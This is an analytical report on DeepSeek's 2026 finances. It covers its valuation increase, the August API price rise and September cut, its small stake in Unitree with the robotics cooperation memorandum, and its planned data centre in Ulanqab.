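DeepSeek's valuation rose 42% from June's post-money figure to August's pre-money figure (500 ÷ 351 = 1.42). These two figures are comparable because both include the cash from the first round and exclude any from the second. On paper, the 10 billion yuan that Tencent reportedly invested in June had grown to about 14.2 billion, though Tencent could not sell if the reported lock-up is real.

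The size of the increase depends on the valuation used for June. Dina's July article calculates a rise of about 40% by comparing $71 billion with a round figure of $50 billion for June. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) gives the first round a pre-money valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan. Adding the money raised in June would bring that to around 418 billion yuan, so the price would have risen by only a fifth. Filings by first-round investors rule out this lower valuation because they show what those investors paid for their shares.

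Press reports offer revenue as one direct explanation for the higher price. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was approaching $500 million and that this was helping both the fundraising and the plans for a listing. In the May transcript, Liang says DeepSeek might reach revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars during the year, so investors in July would have seen this starting to happen.

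The planned listing probably helped too, although this is a guess about investors' motives. Bloomberg reported the preparations alongside the new round. In June, investors had no clear way to sell the shares they were buying, and at least one investor had declined partly for that reason. By July there was talk of a 2027 listing on the STAR Market, where new shares had been rising several-fold on their first day. Investors who expected a similar gain could accept a price 42% higher than the previous group paid.

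It is also possible that the June price was low. Liang told the investors in May that he had chosen those whose interests were closest to DeepSeek's and who were least hostile to it. Choosing them on those grounds may have meant accepting a lower price. If so, investors who missed out in June would have been willing to pay more in July, and several of the investors in the August talks were new. However, no source reports that Liang refused a higher bid.

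New models are a weaker explanation. The final V4 releases, on 31 July and 13 August, came too late to set the price, because Bloomberg had already reported the valuation of at least 480 billion yuan in mid-July. They may have helped the talks restart.

A higher price also doesn't explain why DeepSeek wanted the money. In May Liang doubted that he could find enough chips to spend even 20 billion yuan that year, and he told investors that money was certainly not the problem. Two months later he was looking for as much again as he had just raised. Perhaps chip supply had improved, or DeepSeek's plans had grown, since by August it intended to spend part of the money on its own data centres. Liang may also have decided to sell shares while investors were keen, whether or not he could use the cash at once.

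## August 2026: the API price rise and DeepSeek's revenue

On 6 August, DeepSeek told developers that it would soon raise prices across the board for its API (application programming interface), the service through which other companies' software sends text to its models and receives answers. It said the rise would probably be large and that developers should plan their use accordingly. 金融界's *DeepSeek公告：API服务将大幅涨价* (2026) reproduces the notice, and 每日经济新闻 had it online by 10:42 that morning.

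Accounts of that week disagree on whether the warning came days before the funding round reopened or on the same day. Bloomberg reported on the round the day of the warning, but Caijing had reported earlier that talks with investors had resumed.

DeepSeek then announced the new prices on 13 August, when it also released the final version of V4-Pro, the larger of its two main models. The prices took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August, according to DeepSeek's change log. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives the date as 16 August, because it was still the 16th in Europe and America.

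### Prices before and after

DeepSeek charges by the token, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost the most. Input tokens, which the customer sends, cost less, or very little if DeepSeek has recently processed the same text and kept the results (cached input). The table gives dollars per million tokens. The V4 prices come from DeepSeek's price lists from before and after the rise, and the V4.1-Flash prices come from Franzen.

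| Model and period | Hours | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | all | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August | off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | all | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August | off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| | peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
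| | peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

On weekdays the peak rates apply for three hours in the morning, starting at 9:00 Beijing time, and for four hours in the afternoon, starting at 14:00. These periods make up 35 of the week's 168 hours but cover most of the working day in Chinese offices and, in summer, the morning in Paris and Berlin. American office hours are entirely off-peak.

The August price increases ranged from about 50% to 1,100%. The price of V4-Pro's cached input at peak hours rose the most, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) put that 1,100% increase in its headline. Output prices rose to between 2.3 and 4.7 times their old level.

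Reports differ on whether this was DeepSeek's second increase in a row. Rao (2026), in *DeepSeek is preparing users for a big price hike*, treats the August warning as separate from a mid-July increase for peak-hour use, which was meant to ease the load on DeepSeek's servers. AfterDawn's *DeepSeek set to increase prices significantly* (2026), however, cites the South China Morning Post as calling the August rise the company's first significant increase. Both could be right, because customers do not seem to have been charged the July surcharge. Rao gives the output price on 6 August as $0.28, the same as before, and Caixin describes V4-Pro's old rates as flat. DeepSeek probably announced peak pricing in July and introduced it in August as part of the larger rise.

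Before the August rise, V4-Pro's price had fallen. At its April launch it cost $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Hassann (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Is Now Permanent* that DeepSeek then offered it at 75% off and made the discount permanent on 22 May. The August rise was much smaller relative to the launch prices. Output cost 14% more during peak hours and 43% less at other times, and new input was cheaper at any hour. V4-Flash had not been discounted before August and had cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output since April.

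### One developer's bill

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent, a program that works through a task in many steps and sends the model the same project files at each step. In a month it uses a billion tokens: 800 million of cached input, 150 million of new input and 50 million of output. On V4-Flash at the old prices, the bill was

(800 × $0.0028) + (150 × $0.14) + (50 × $0.28) = $37.24.

The same calculation for the other prices gives the table below. The American prices are those Franzen listed in September.

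| Model | Bill if all use is off-peak | Bill if all use is at peak |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | $37 | $37 |
| V4-Flash, from 17 August | $72 | $143 |
| V4-Pro, before 17 August | $112 | $112 |
| V4-Pro, from 17 August | $216 | $431 |
| V4.1-Flash, from 10 September | $55 | $110 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,920 | $1,920 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | $2,400 | $2,400 |

The August rise roughly doubled this developer's bill off-peak and nearly quadrupled it at peak. The 1,100% increase in the price of cached input has a small effect on the total because cached input makes up only $35 of V4-Pro's $431 bill. That bill is still less than a fifth of the one for Claude Opus 5. The comparison assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for the same work, which is rarely true.

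DeepSeek's price advantage over the cheapest American models was much smaller. The day before the final V4-Flash came out, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. From 17 August, V4-Flash cost more than Luna at peak hours for both input and output.

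### What it costs to produce a token

The main cost of answering a request is chip time. A server costs nearly the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per token falls as the server handles more tokens. If a hypothetical server costs $20 an hour and produces 100 million tokens in that hour, each million costs $0.20, and DeepSeek would have made a profit at V4-Flash's old output price of $0.28 per million. If customers request only 25 million tokens, each million costs $0.80, and DeepSeek would have lost money at the old price.

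Much of the saving on a busy server comes from batching. To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic when there is only one request. If the chips handle many requests together, they can use each reading for all of them. The size of a batch is limited because each request needs its own memory and large batches slow down each answer. Input is cheaper than output because the chips can process a long passage in parallel but have to write the answer one token at a time.

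Caching avoids some of the work. As a model reads, it produces intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache. DeepSeek began saving these to disk in August 2024, explaining at the time that much of what customers send is repeated, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. When the same text arrives again, the server loads the saved results instead of recomputing them. A cached token on V4-Flash used to cost a fiftieth as much as a new one. According to DeepSeek's launch notice, V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter as much of the chips' fast memory and an eighth as much disk storage as the previous generation's.

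Demand also varies through the day. DeepSeek needs enough chips for Chinese office hours, and at night some of them sit idle unless its researchers can use them. Moving a customer's job from the afternoon to the night frees a chip when chips are scarce and uses one that DeepSeek has already paid for, so the job can be worth serving at half price.

### Revenue and margin before the rise

The Information reported in July that DeepSeek had annualised revenue of nearly $500 million, or about $42 million a month. The same report put its gross margin above 50%, meaning DeepSeek spent less than 50 cents to deliver each dollar of sales. Gross margin excludes the cost of research and training new models, so the company could still be losing money overall. Neither figure can be checked without published accounts.

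A margin of just over 50% would be well below the 84% implied by DeepSeek's published figure for R1, a 545% profit on cost (5.45 ÷ 6.45 as a share of revenue). Lower prices since then may explain the gap, or The Information's sources may have counted the cost of the free chatbot. Either way, DeepSeek was apparently not selling tokens at a loss in July, so it did not need higher prices to cover the cost of serving customers.

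DeepSeek, however, was earning little from heavy use. OpenCode, a coding platform, said V4-Flash processed 8 trillion tokens for its users on 1 August alone, 每日经济新闻 reported. Five trillion were part of a free trial, and developers paid for the other three. With the same mix of tokens as in the example above, 3 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $112,000 at the old prices, or $41 million a year. At the August prices, they would bring in two to four times as much. DeepSeek would not necessarily receive all of that, since other companies can also host the model.

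### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably and encourage customers to move work to quieter hours. There is fairly good evidence that it was short of computing power. In May, Liang had told investors that chips were hard to get, and DeepSeek had reportedly planned a peak surcharge in July to relieve its servers. Its price list also capped simultaneous requests at 500 for V4-Pro, compared with 2,500 for V4-Flash. If DeepSeek had only wanted more revenue, it could have raised prices equally at all hours.

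At the same time, demand for V4-Flash was growing, and DeepSeek had a limited number of chips to run it on. On 4 August the preview version was the most-used model of the past week on OpenRouter, and the final version, only days old, was eighth. According to DeepSeek's change log, the final version was far better at agent tasks but had the same structure and size as the preview. It should therefore have cost about the same to run, so the price rise is unlikely to reflect the expense of a bigger model.

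In that position, a company can gain from a price rise even if many customers leave. Suppose DeepSeek had a 50% gross margin on V4-Flash at the old price, so it kept 50 cents of every dollar of sales. At the off-peak August prices, the developer in the example pays $1.92 for tokens that used to cost $1, and DeepSeek keeps $1.42. It could lose about 65% of its volume and still make the same gross profit, with chips left over for research. This assumes that DeepSeek has a use for those chips, which seems safe because it was trying to buy as many as it could.

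DeepSeek may also have raised prices with investors and its planned listing in mind. Rai points out that Liang would, for the first time, have to balance investors' expectations against rapid growth and the cost of computing infrastructure. Higher revenue would help to justify a higher share price. But the timing is weak evidence for this motive. DeepSeek cut its prices again on 10 September, before the second round had appeared in the company register. That would have been an odd time for a cut if the main aim was to impress investors, although DeepSeek may have expected lower prices to attract enough extra business to make up for it.

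The September price cut fits better with the explanation that DeepSeek raised prices in August because it was short of capacity. The cut came once each chip could do more. DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash let it serve more users at lower cost and that it was passing on the savings.

DeepSeek also had room to charge more. 金融界 cites a Reuters report that a version of DeepSeek's flagship model was the cheapest to run so far in tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, at less than a hundredth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Among Chinese models, V4-Pro's peak price in August was close to that of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which Franzen lists at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost far more, at $3 and $15. Others were cheaper, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.10 and $0.30. While DeepSeek charged more, at least one Chinese competitor, the delivery company Meituan,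 was temporarily offering its LongCat-2.0 at about 60% below the standard price.

### How much of the rise lasted

The September prices reversed all of the rise for some customers and part of it for others. V4-Flash input prices returned almost exactly to their old level during off-peak hours, but output still cost more than twice as much as in July. V4-Pro users did better because they moved to V4.1-Flash on 14 September and got its lower rate, as TechNode (2026) reported. The developer in the example, who paid $112 a month for V4-Pro before the rise, would now pay $55 off-peak or $110 at peak. V4.1-Flash is a smaller model, but DeepSeek says it outperformed V4-Pro in its own and outside tests.

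DeepSeek made a smaller price reduction in November. It had launched a web-search service for developers on 17 October at 5 yuan per 1,000 successful requests. Since 18 November, customers have paid only for tokens when a DeepSeek model starts the search itself, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek调整API计费* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek drops separate fees for model-triggered web searches* (2026) adds that the change also covers image searches.

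There is little public evidence of how many customers left or cut back after August. Customers could easily have left, because a developer can switch hosts without changing models. By 8 October the price tracker *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 providers of V4.1-Flash. One of them, Morph, charged $0.023 for new input and $0.424 for output, both below DeepSeek's off-peak prices. The developer in the example would pay about $33 a month there, compared with $55 at DeepSeek.

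DeepSeek charged less than Morph for cached input, at $0.003 off-peak against $0.01. With the same ratio of new input to output, DeepSeek becomes cheaper overall once cached input passes about 95% of all tokens. Long-running agents can reach that level, so DeepSeek may keep some of its heaviest users on price alone. Because DeepSeek gives the model away, competing hosts limit how much it can charge other customers.

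## August 2026: the stake in Unitree and the agreement on robot models

On the evening of 6 August, the same day DeepSeek warned developers about prices, Unitree announced who would receive shares in its listing. The details of DeepSeek's purchase are much firmer than those of its funding round because they come from Unitree's official offering announcement (宇树科技, 2026). DeepSeek bought 933,399 shares at 150.80 yuan each, for a total of 140.8 million yuan. It agreed to hold them for 36 months from the first day of trading, 19 August 2026, so it can't sell before August 2029.

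The stake is small, and how small depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Number of shares | DeepSeek's part |
|---|---|---|
| The strategic placement | 8,089,286 | 11.5% |
| The whole offering | 40,446,434 | 2.31% |
| All of Unitree after the listing | 404,464,340 | 0.23% |

Some reports mix up the first two rows. 鞭牛士's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026) gives the stake as 2.31% of the placement, which would be about 187,000 shares. China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics prices Shanghai IPO as RMB 61 BN* (2026), which summarizes a Caixin story, correctly gives it as 2.31% of the offering.

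DeepSeek's 0.23% stake gives it no real influence over Unitree. According to 金融界, the delivery company Meituan, the largest outside shareholder, held 9.65% before the listing. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, controlled more than two thirds of the votes. The purchase cost DeepSeek less than half a percent of what outside investors had paid into its first funding round.

DeepSeek committed to the deal before its second round reopened. The placement investors had signed their agreements by the time 宇树科技 (2026) issued a preliminary notice on 31 July, and they had to pay by 5 August, a day before Unitree set the price. According to 鞭牛士, DeepSeek had agreed to spend up to 155 million yuan. Investors in the second round had not yet signed, so DeepSeek must have paid from money it already had.

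### The price and the demand

Unitree sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, valuing it at 61 billion yuan ($9 billion). It raised 6.1 billion yuan, or 5.9 billion after costs, more than the 4.2 billion it had planned. The exchange accepted the application on 20 March and Unitree completed its registration on 2 July, only a little over 100 days later, according to 澎湃新闻's *DeepSeek、腾讯，获宇树科技战略配售* (2026).

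The offer price was 219 times Unitree's 2025 earnings per share, compared with an industry average of about 39. That multiple somewhat overstates the gap because the calculation uses the lower of two profit figures. Unitree's net profit was 278 million yuan, or 590 million without one-off items, according to 人民網日本語版's *中国のロボット企業・宇樹科技が上場へ DeepSeekに93.3万株を割り当て* (2026). On the higher figure, the price was about 103 times earnings, which is still expensive for a company that expected its profit to fall in the first half of 2026.

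Unitree initially set aside about 25.9 million shares of its offering for institutions, and 11,052 accounts placed valid bids for 67.8 billion shares, more than 2,600 times as many. The ratio exaggerates how much money investors were ready to spend, because institutions did not have to pay when they bid and had a strong incentive to ask for a lot, since they expected to receive only a tiny fraction of their request. The average account bid for shares worth about 925 million yuan.

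The ratio does show how valuable a place in the strategic placement was. If Unitree had divided the institutional shares in proportion to the bids, an institution that bid for the maximum of 12.5 million shares would have received about 4,800. DeepSeek received nearly 200 times as many at the same price.

### The other investors in the placement

Unitree lists nine investors in the placement, counting the three portfolios of the state pension reserve as one.

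| Investor | Shares | Paid (million yuan) | Lock-up after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 933,399 | 140.8 | 36 months |
| National Social Security Fund (pension reserve) | 933,402 | 140.8 | 12 months |
| Kunlun Capital (China National Petroleum) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| China Southern Power Grid's investment arm | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
| Tianyi Capital (China Telecom) | 903,290 | 136.2 | 12 months |
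| Shanghai Qishan (Tencent) | 903,290 | 136.2 | at least 12 months |
| CITIC Securities Investment | 808,928 | 122.0 | 24 months |
| First employee plan | 1,356,100 | 204.5 | 12 months |
| Second employee plan | 444,297 | 67.0 | 36 months |

DeepSeek is the only outside investor that must hold its Unitree shares for three full years after the listing. The minimum for an investor of its kind was 12 months. Tencent, which also invested in DeepSeek's first round, must hold its new Unitree shares until 12 months after the listing or 36 months after a Tencent company first acquired Unitree shares, whichever is later. Tencent first invested in Unitree in June 2025, so its lock-up probably ends around the middle of 2028, more than a year before DeepSeek's. Press reports, including 金融界's, often mistakenly give Tencent the same 36-month term as DeepSeek.

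### Who may join a strategic placement

A company can't simply offer placement shares to anyone it likes. Under the Shanghai exchange's rules, as revised in 2025, Unitree chose its investors from four groups:

- a subsidiary of the sponsor, the securities firm that runs the listing
- plans through which the company's own managers and core staff invest
- large insurers and national investment funds that intend to hold for the long term
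- large companies, or their subsidiaries, that have a strategic cooperation with the issuer or a "vision" of long-term cooperation

The sponsor, CITIC Securities, had to take part. Its subsidiary must buy 2% of any offering above 5 billion yuan, up to 1 billion yuan, so the sponsor risks some of its own money at the price it helped set.

DeepSeek could qualify for the shares only as a large company that had a cooperative relationship with Unitree or intended to form one. It therefore needed some evidence of cooperation, though the eligibility wording does not specify a signed contract. CITIC and the law firm JunZeJun had to check each investor's eligibility. 每日经济新闻 reported that Unitree justified DeepSeek's place by describing it as a large company that had important resources in the same industry or supply chain and could make Unitree more competitive.

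Other companies on the STAR Market have used cooperation agreements for the same purpose. When the Chinese AI company CloudWalk listed there in 2022, under an earlier version of the rules, the law firm Deheng examined whether an investment company owned by the developer of a Shanghai science park was eligible. As evidence that it was, Deheng cited the developer's size, with assets of about 94 billion yuan, and a strategic cooperation agreement with CloudWalk. The investment company's business was providing start-ups with offices, finance and introductions to other firms, so an agreement of this kind can evidently meet the test without any joint research.

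The test still seems easy to pass, since Unitree's other corporate investors include an oil company, a power grid operator and a telecoms group. All three could use robots, but none is an obvious partner for developing them. DeepSeek and Unitree would probably have agreed on some kind of memorandum even if DeepSeek had only wanted the shares, so its existence is weak evidence of a serious research plan, and its contents are more informative.

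### What each side promised

Wang told investors at an online meeting on 7 August that the two companies had signed a "strategic cooperation memorandum". It covers three areas, which are broad enough to include almost anything either company does. 第一财经's *宇树科技王兴兴：公司与DeepSeek将在AGI、高性能通用机器人、AI大模型三方面开展重点合作* (2026) lists them as joint research towards artificial general intelligence, cooperation on high-performance general-purpose robots, and cooperation on large AI models.

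鞭牛士 reports that Unitree will give priority to DeepSeek when it buys model-training services and technical solutions, and that DeepSeek will give priority to Unitree when it buys robots or explores uses of AI in them. Both companies remain free to work with others. 鞭牛士 also reports that the two will combine DeepSeek's models with Unitree's mechanical engineering and motion control.

Wang also said that DeepSeek would offer Unitree competitive commercial terms and technical support with model architecture, building computing clusters and running data centres, if there were any. This sounds more like a supplier helping a customer train its own models than a joint laboratory. It also fits DeepSeek's unusual ability to train and run large models with limited hardware.

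Unitree would provide DeepSeek with robots and the data they produce. Unitree wrote in the announcement that a partner with large models could help its robots understand complex surroundings and handle unfamiliar situations, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek参与宇树科技上市配售，金额约1.41亿元* (2026). The published descriptions of the memorandum do not include a budget, a deadline or a specific model that the two companies would build.

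### What a robot model has to do

Chinese manufacturers, Unitree included, have already shown that they can build cheap robots that walk, run and perform rehearsed routines on stage. It is much harder for a robot to follow an instruction in a place it has never seen. Suppose someone tells a humanoid to put a screwdriver away in a drawer. The robot has to find both objects in its camera images, work out that the drawer must be open first, reach for the handle, pull with the right force, and notice if its hand slips. The model that controls it repeats one calculation many times a second:

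next movements = model(camera images, positions of the joints, instruction)

The images change after each short movement, so the model has to calculate again. A robot with 30 joints that updates its movements 50 times a second needs 1,500 values every second. A late answer can be as bad as a wrong one because the robot may already be falling.

A language model can interpret the instruction and break it into steps, because people have written a great deal about drawers and screwdrivers. But text contains almost no record of how far to turn a wrist or how hard to grip a handle. To learn that, the model needs examples that pair a robot's camera images with its movements. Robot makers collect these by having human operators repeatedly guide humanoids through tasks such as folding clothes and opening doors. A model then learns to predict the operator's movements from the images.

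Such data is far scarcer than text because someone has to produce each example with a physical machine. The training data also has to include mistakes and recoveries, because a robot that drifts slightly off course soon reaches a position the operator never showed it.

DeepSeek has only some of the skills needed for this work. 鞭牛士, citing Reuters, reported that its strengths in August were coding, mathematics and reasoning at low prices, and that it lacked an integrated system for handling images and text together. DeepSeek had published research on models that combine vision and language, including VL2, but had not built that work into its main products. V4.1-Flash is also too large for a typical robot's onboard computer, since its 552 billion parameters would take up about 552 gigabytes even at one byte each. A robot could use a model of that size over a network for planning, but it would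 need a smaller, faster one on board to control its limbs.

### Unitree's own models and its budget

Unitree also develops its own models, under the name UnifoLM. On 7 September it presented UnifoLM-X2-1.0 with a demonstration of robots fighting each other without human control. It described the system as a real-time world model, which predicts how a scene will change so that the robot can act on the prediction. 董 and 任 (2026) report this in *宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*, where they present the model as Unitree's work and do not mention DeepSeek.

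Model development is the largest use Unitree has given for the money from its listing, but sources give different amounts. 金融界 puts it at nearly half of the proceeds, which would be about 3 billion of the 6.1 billion yuan raised. *宇树科技为何砸20亿押注大模型？* (购机指南局, 2026), a self-published post that gets the listing date wrong, gives about 2 billion. The two would be consistent if "nearly half" refers to the 4.2 billion Unitree originally planned to raise, since 2 billion is 48% of that. Unitree would then have assigned about a third of the money it raised to models.

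Even 2 billion yuan is a large sum for Unitree, which spent a total of 145 million on research and development in 2025. Some of it could go to DeepSeek, which has priority as a supplier of training services. If DeepSeek won only 7% of that budget, its sales to Unitree would match what it paid for the shares, although providing the services would use up some of that income.

However, DeepSeek has competition for the work. On 1 June Nvidia announced a robotics system for researchers based on Unitree's H2 humanoid, with Nvidia's onboard computer and Isaac GR00T robot models, according to China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026). In November researchers at Apple published HALO, a control system tested on Unitree's smaller G1. 胡 (2026) reported in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* that HALO succeeded 91% of the time on average in 360 trials of single tasks, in six real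 places that the robot had not scanned beforehand.

That is an impressive result for unfamiliar surroundings, but the technology still has far to go. If a job consists of ten such tasks, each with an independent 91% chance of success, the robot completes the whole job only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39).

### The shares since the listing

Unitree's shares opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August, more than seven times the offer price, and closed at 845. For a few minutes DeepSeek's stake was worth over a billion yuan. Within a month the shares had lost more than half their opening value. Most new listings from August also fell after their first day. Unitree's shares hit a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October and had doubled by 10 November, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026).

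The table gives the value of DeepSeek's 933,399 shares at each price.

| Date | Share price (yuan) | DeepSeek's stake (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 | 141 |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100.00 | 1,027 |
| 19 August, close | 845.00 | 789 |
| 18 September, close | 514.98 | 481 |
| 15 October, low of the day | 404.03 | 377 |
| 10 November, high of the day | 809.00 | 755 |
| 23 November, late morning | 651.89 | 608 |
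| 30 November, early afternoon | 818.25 | 764 |

The 23 November price, taken from *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (卢, 2026), already included a rise of more than 10% that day. A week later the shares were another 26% higher, at 818.25 yuan, according to *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (东方财富网, 2026). At that price, DeepSeek's stake was worth about $113 million, more than five times what it had paid.

The paper gain of 623 million yuan ($92 million) equals about two months of DeepSeek's revenue at the rate The Information reported in July. DeepSeek can't sell the shares until the lock-up ends, and their price could rise or fall sharply before then. On 30 November they traded at nearly 1,200 times Unitree's 2025 net profit. They would have to fall 82% from that price before DeepSeek lost money.

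Kunlun Capital, another investor in the placement, has taken a more concrete step with Unitree than DeepSeek has. Kunlun and another subsidiary of China National Petroleum have agreed to form a joint venture with Unitree and a Beijing technology company, according to a notice from Beijing's market regulator that 胡 cites. The venture would supply robots for industrial use. Kunlun accepted a lock-up only a third as long as DeepSeek's, so a long lock-up is not a reliable sign of how closely an investor will work with Unitree.

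### Why DeepSeek bought the shares

The purchase could be a research partnership, a financial investment, a contribution to Chinese industry, or some combination of these. The best evidence for a partnership is the purchasing terms and DeepSeek's willingness to hold its shares for three years when other companies held theirs for one. DIGITIMES's *What the DeepSeek-Unitree tie-up reveals about China's hard-tech financing* (2026) also points out that DeepSeek bought the shares itself, rather than Liang or a fund associated with him. If the aim were simply to make money for Liang, one might have expected him or such a fund to be the investor.

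But DeepSeek did not need shares to work on robots. Unitree's G1+ humanoid, released in September, costs 95,000 yuan, so the money DeepSeek spent on shares would have bought nearly 1,500 of them. Nvidia and Apple both use Unitree's machines, and neither bought shares in the placement. Robots also came last on the roadmap Liang described to investors in May. If he is still following that order, the memorandum mainly gives DeepSeek a partner for later work on robots.

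The purchase was attractive as a financial investment, because new STAR Market shares had been rising more than fivefold on their first day and the placement guaranteed an allocation larger than any ordinary bidder could get. DeepSeek also had cash to spare, because it was struggling to find enough chips to buy. The long lock-up counts against a financial motive, unless Unitree insisted on it. An investor interested only in the first-day rise would want to sell as early as possible, and three years is a long time to hold a volatile share bought at 219 times earnings. The sum was also too small to make much difference to DeepSeek, which was about to raise tens of billions of yuan.

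The argument about national industry depends partly on DeepSeek's second investment, in the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT. DeepSeek put about 175 million yuan into CXMT's listing, according to 智通财经's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026). The two investments total about 316 million yuan ($47 million), and both went to Chinese hardware companies that listed in Shanghai within weeks of each other. In the Unitree placement, DeepSeek bought shares alongside the state pension reserve and three state-owned groups.

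The CXMT figure is less certain than the one for Unitree. 智通财经 attributes both purchases to DeepSeek's funds, but the registered buyer of the Unitree stake is DeepSeek itself, so the details for CXMT could be wrong too. CXMT is more directly connected to DeepSeek's business than Unitree is. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and a company that can't get enough chips has good reason to support a domestic supplier, whatever the government wants.

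None of these sources reports that officials asked DeepSeek to invest. DeepSeek may still have expected to benefit from supporting two prominent listings on the exchange where it reportedly hoped to list, especially since it was said to have hired Unitree's sponsor, CITIC Securities, for its own offering. This is speculation, but it would explain why DeepSeek accepted terms that a purely financial investor would have disliked.

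DeepSeek probably bought the stake for a mixture of reasons. It had spare cash and an unusually good chance to buy the shares, and for a small outlay it gained a possible customer and a preferred supplier of robots. The size of the investment suggests robotics was still a side interest for DeepSeek in August. Unitree's future accounts may give a better indication if they show how much of its model budget goes to DeepSeek.

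## What the money is for: data centres, chips and staff

DeepSeek's shares in Unitree and CXMT together cost about 0.3 billion yuan, a small fraction of the tens of billions it was raising. 智通财经 reports that the new capital was mainly for computing infrastructure, model development, and attracting and keeping staff. DeepSeek can need this much money and still be known for making good models cheaply, because that reputation comes from the cost of only one step in making them.

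### From one training run to a data centre

DeepSeek earned its reputation for thrift with V3, the model on which it built R1. Its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. The run used 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or a little under two months on 2,048 of them, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour per chip. DeepSeek noted that the figure excluded its earlier research and trial runs.

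The trials before a final training run can easily cost more than the run itself. Researchers test new structures, data and training methods on smaller models first, and many of the tests lead nowhere. If a laboratory runs 100 trials and each uses 5% as much chip time as the final run, together they use five times as much chip time as that run. DeepSeek has not published how much it spends on trials.

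The final training run also gets more expensive as models grow. In May, Liang told investors that matching the largest American models would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Renting that many for two months, at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, would cost about $290 million, roughly fifty times the V3 figure.

Serving users is a separate cost that continues for as long as people use the models. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's revenue was nearly $500 million a year and its gross margin was above 50%. If both figures are right, serving its customers cost less than $250 million a year, or about 1.7 billion yuan. It is unclear whether that amount includes the free chatbot. 投中网's *梁文锋的500亿，投向一座北方小城* (2026) puts DeepSeek's monthly users at 129 million.

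None of these costs comes close to 100 billion yuan. A company spends the most when it buys its own chips and constructs buildings for them, because it pays for years of computing up front. Liang has done this on a smaller scale through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which spent nearly 200 million yuan on its first cluster in 2019 and another billion on its second in 2021. According to 投中网, DeepSeek then relied on rented computing power during the V3 and R1 period.

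Owning chips is cheaper than renting them only if they stay busy. High-Flyer kept its second cluster more than 96% occupied in 2022, but AI chips in Chinese computing centres average below 30% utilisation, according to 虎嗅网's *乌兰察布，DeepSeek在这寻找最便宜的Token* (2026). At 30%, each hour of useful work costs about three times as much as at 96%. DeepSeek probably runs less risk of idle machines than most owners, because it has more customers than it can comfortably serve and its researchers can use spare chips at night.

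### A gigawatt in Inner Mongolia

DeepSeek has chosen Ulanqab, a city about 350 km north-west of Beijing, as its data-centre site. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported the first sign of this in April, when DeepSeek advertised data-centre jobs there at up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. In June the company began looking for an engineer to design and plan data centres.

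Bloomberg gave a fuller account at the end of July, citing unnamed people. As relayed in 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), DeepSeek plans to add 1 gigawatt of capacity in Ulanqab, partly in its own buildings and partly in leased space. It wants at least some of this running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. A gigawatt would far exceed the capacity of any AI data centre a Chinese company was operating at the time, though American companies were planning sites of 3 and 5 gigawatts. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu (Z.AI), is also working on a 1-gigawatt project.

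DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions, but it has advertised a job helping to build a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus, which is the nearest it has come to confirming the plan. The job could be in Hangzhou, Beijing or Inner Mongolia, so the advertisement is better evidence of the project's size than of its location.

DeepSeek may already be using computers in Ulanqab. An August article on 虎嗅网 reported that the city's big-data bureau lists it, with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, among the companies with model-training projects there. The article infers that DeepSeek uses other companies' data centres. That would also explain why it needed operations staff in April, long before any building of its own could be ready.

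There is much less evidence of construction. In late August five data-centre companies signed agreements for a combined 6.3 gigawatts in Ulanqab. DeepSeek was not one of them, though it could become a tenant of any of them. *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (快科技, 13 October 2026) describes a plan, although its headline states that Liang has already put 40 billion yuan into the city. The 40 billion is an estimate of what the chips would cost. By early December neither DeepSeek nor the press had identified a builder, a signed lease or a finished hall.

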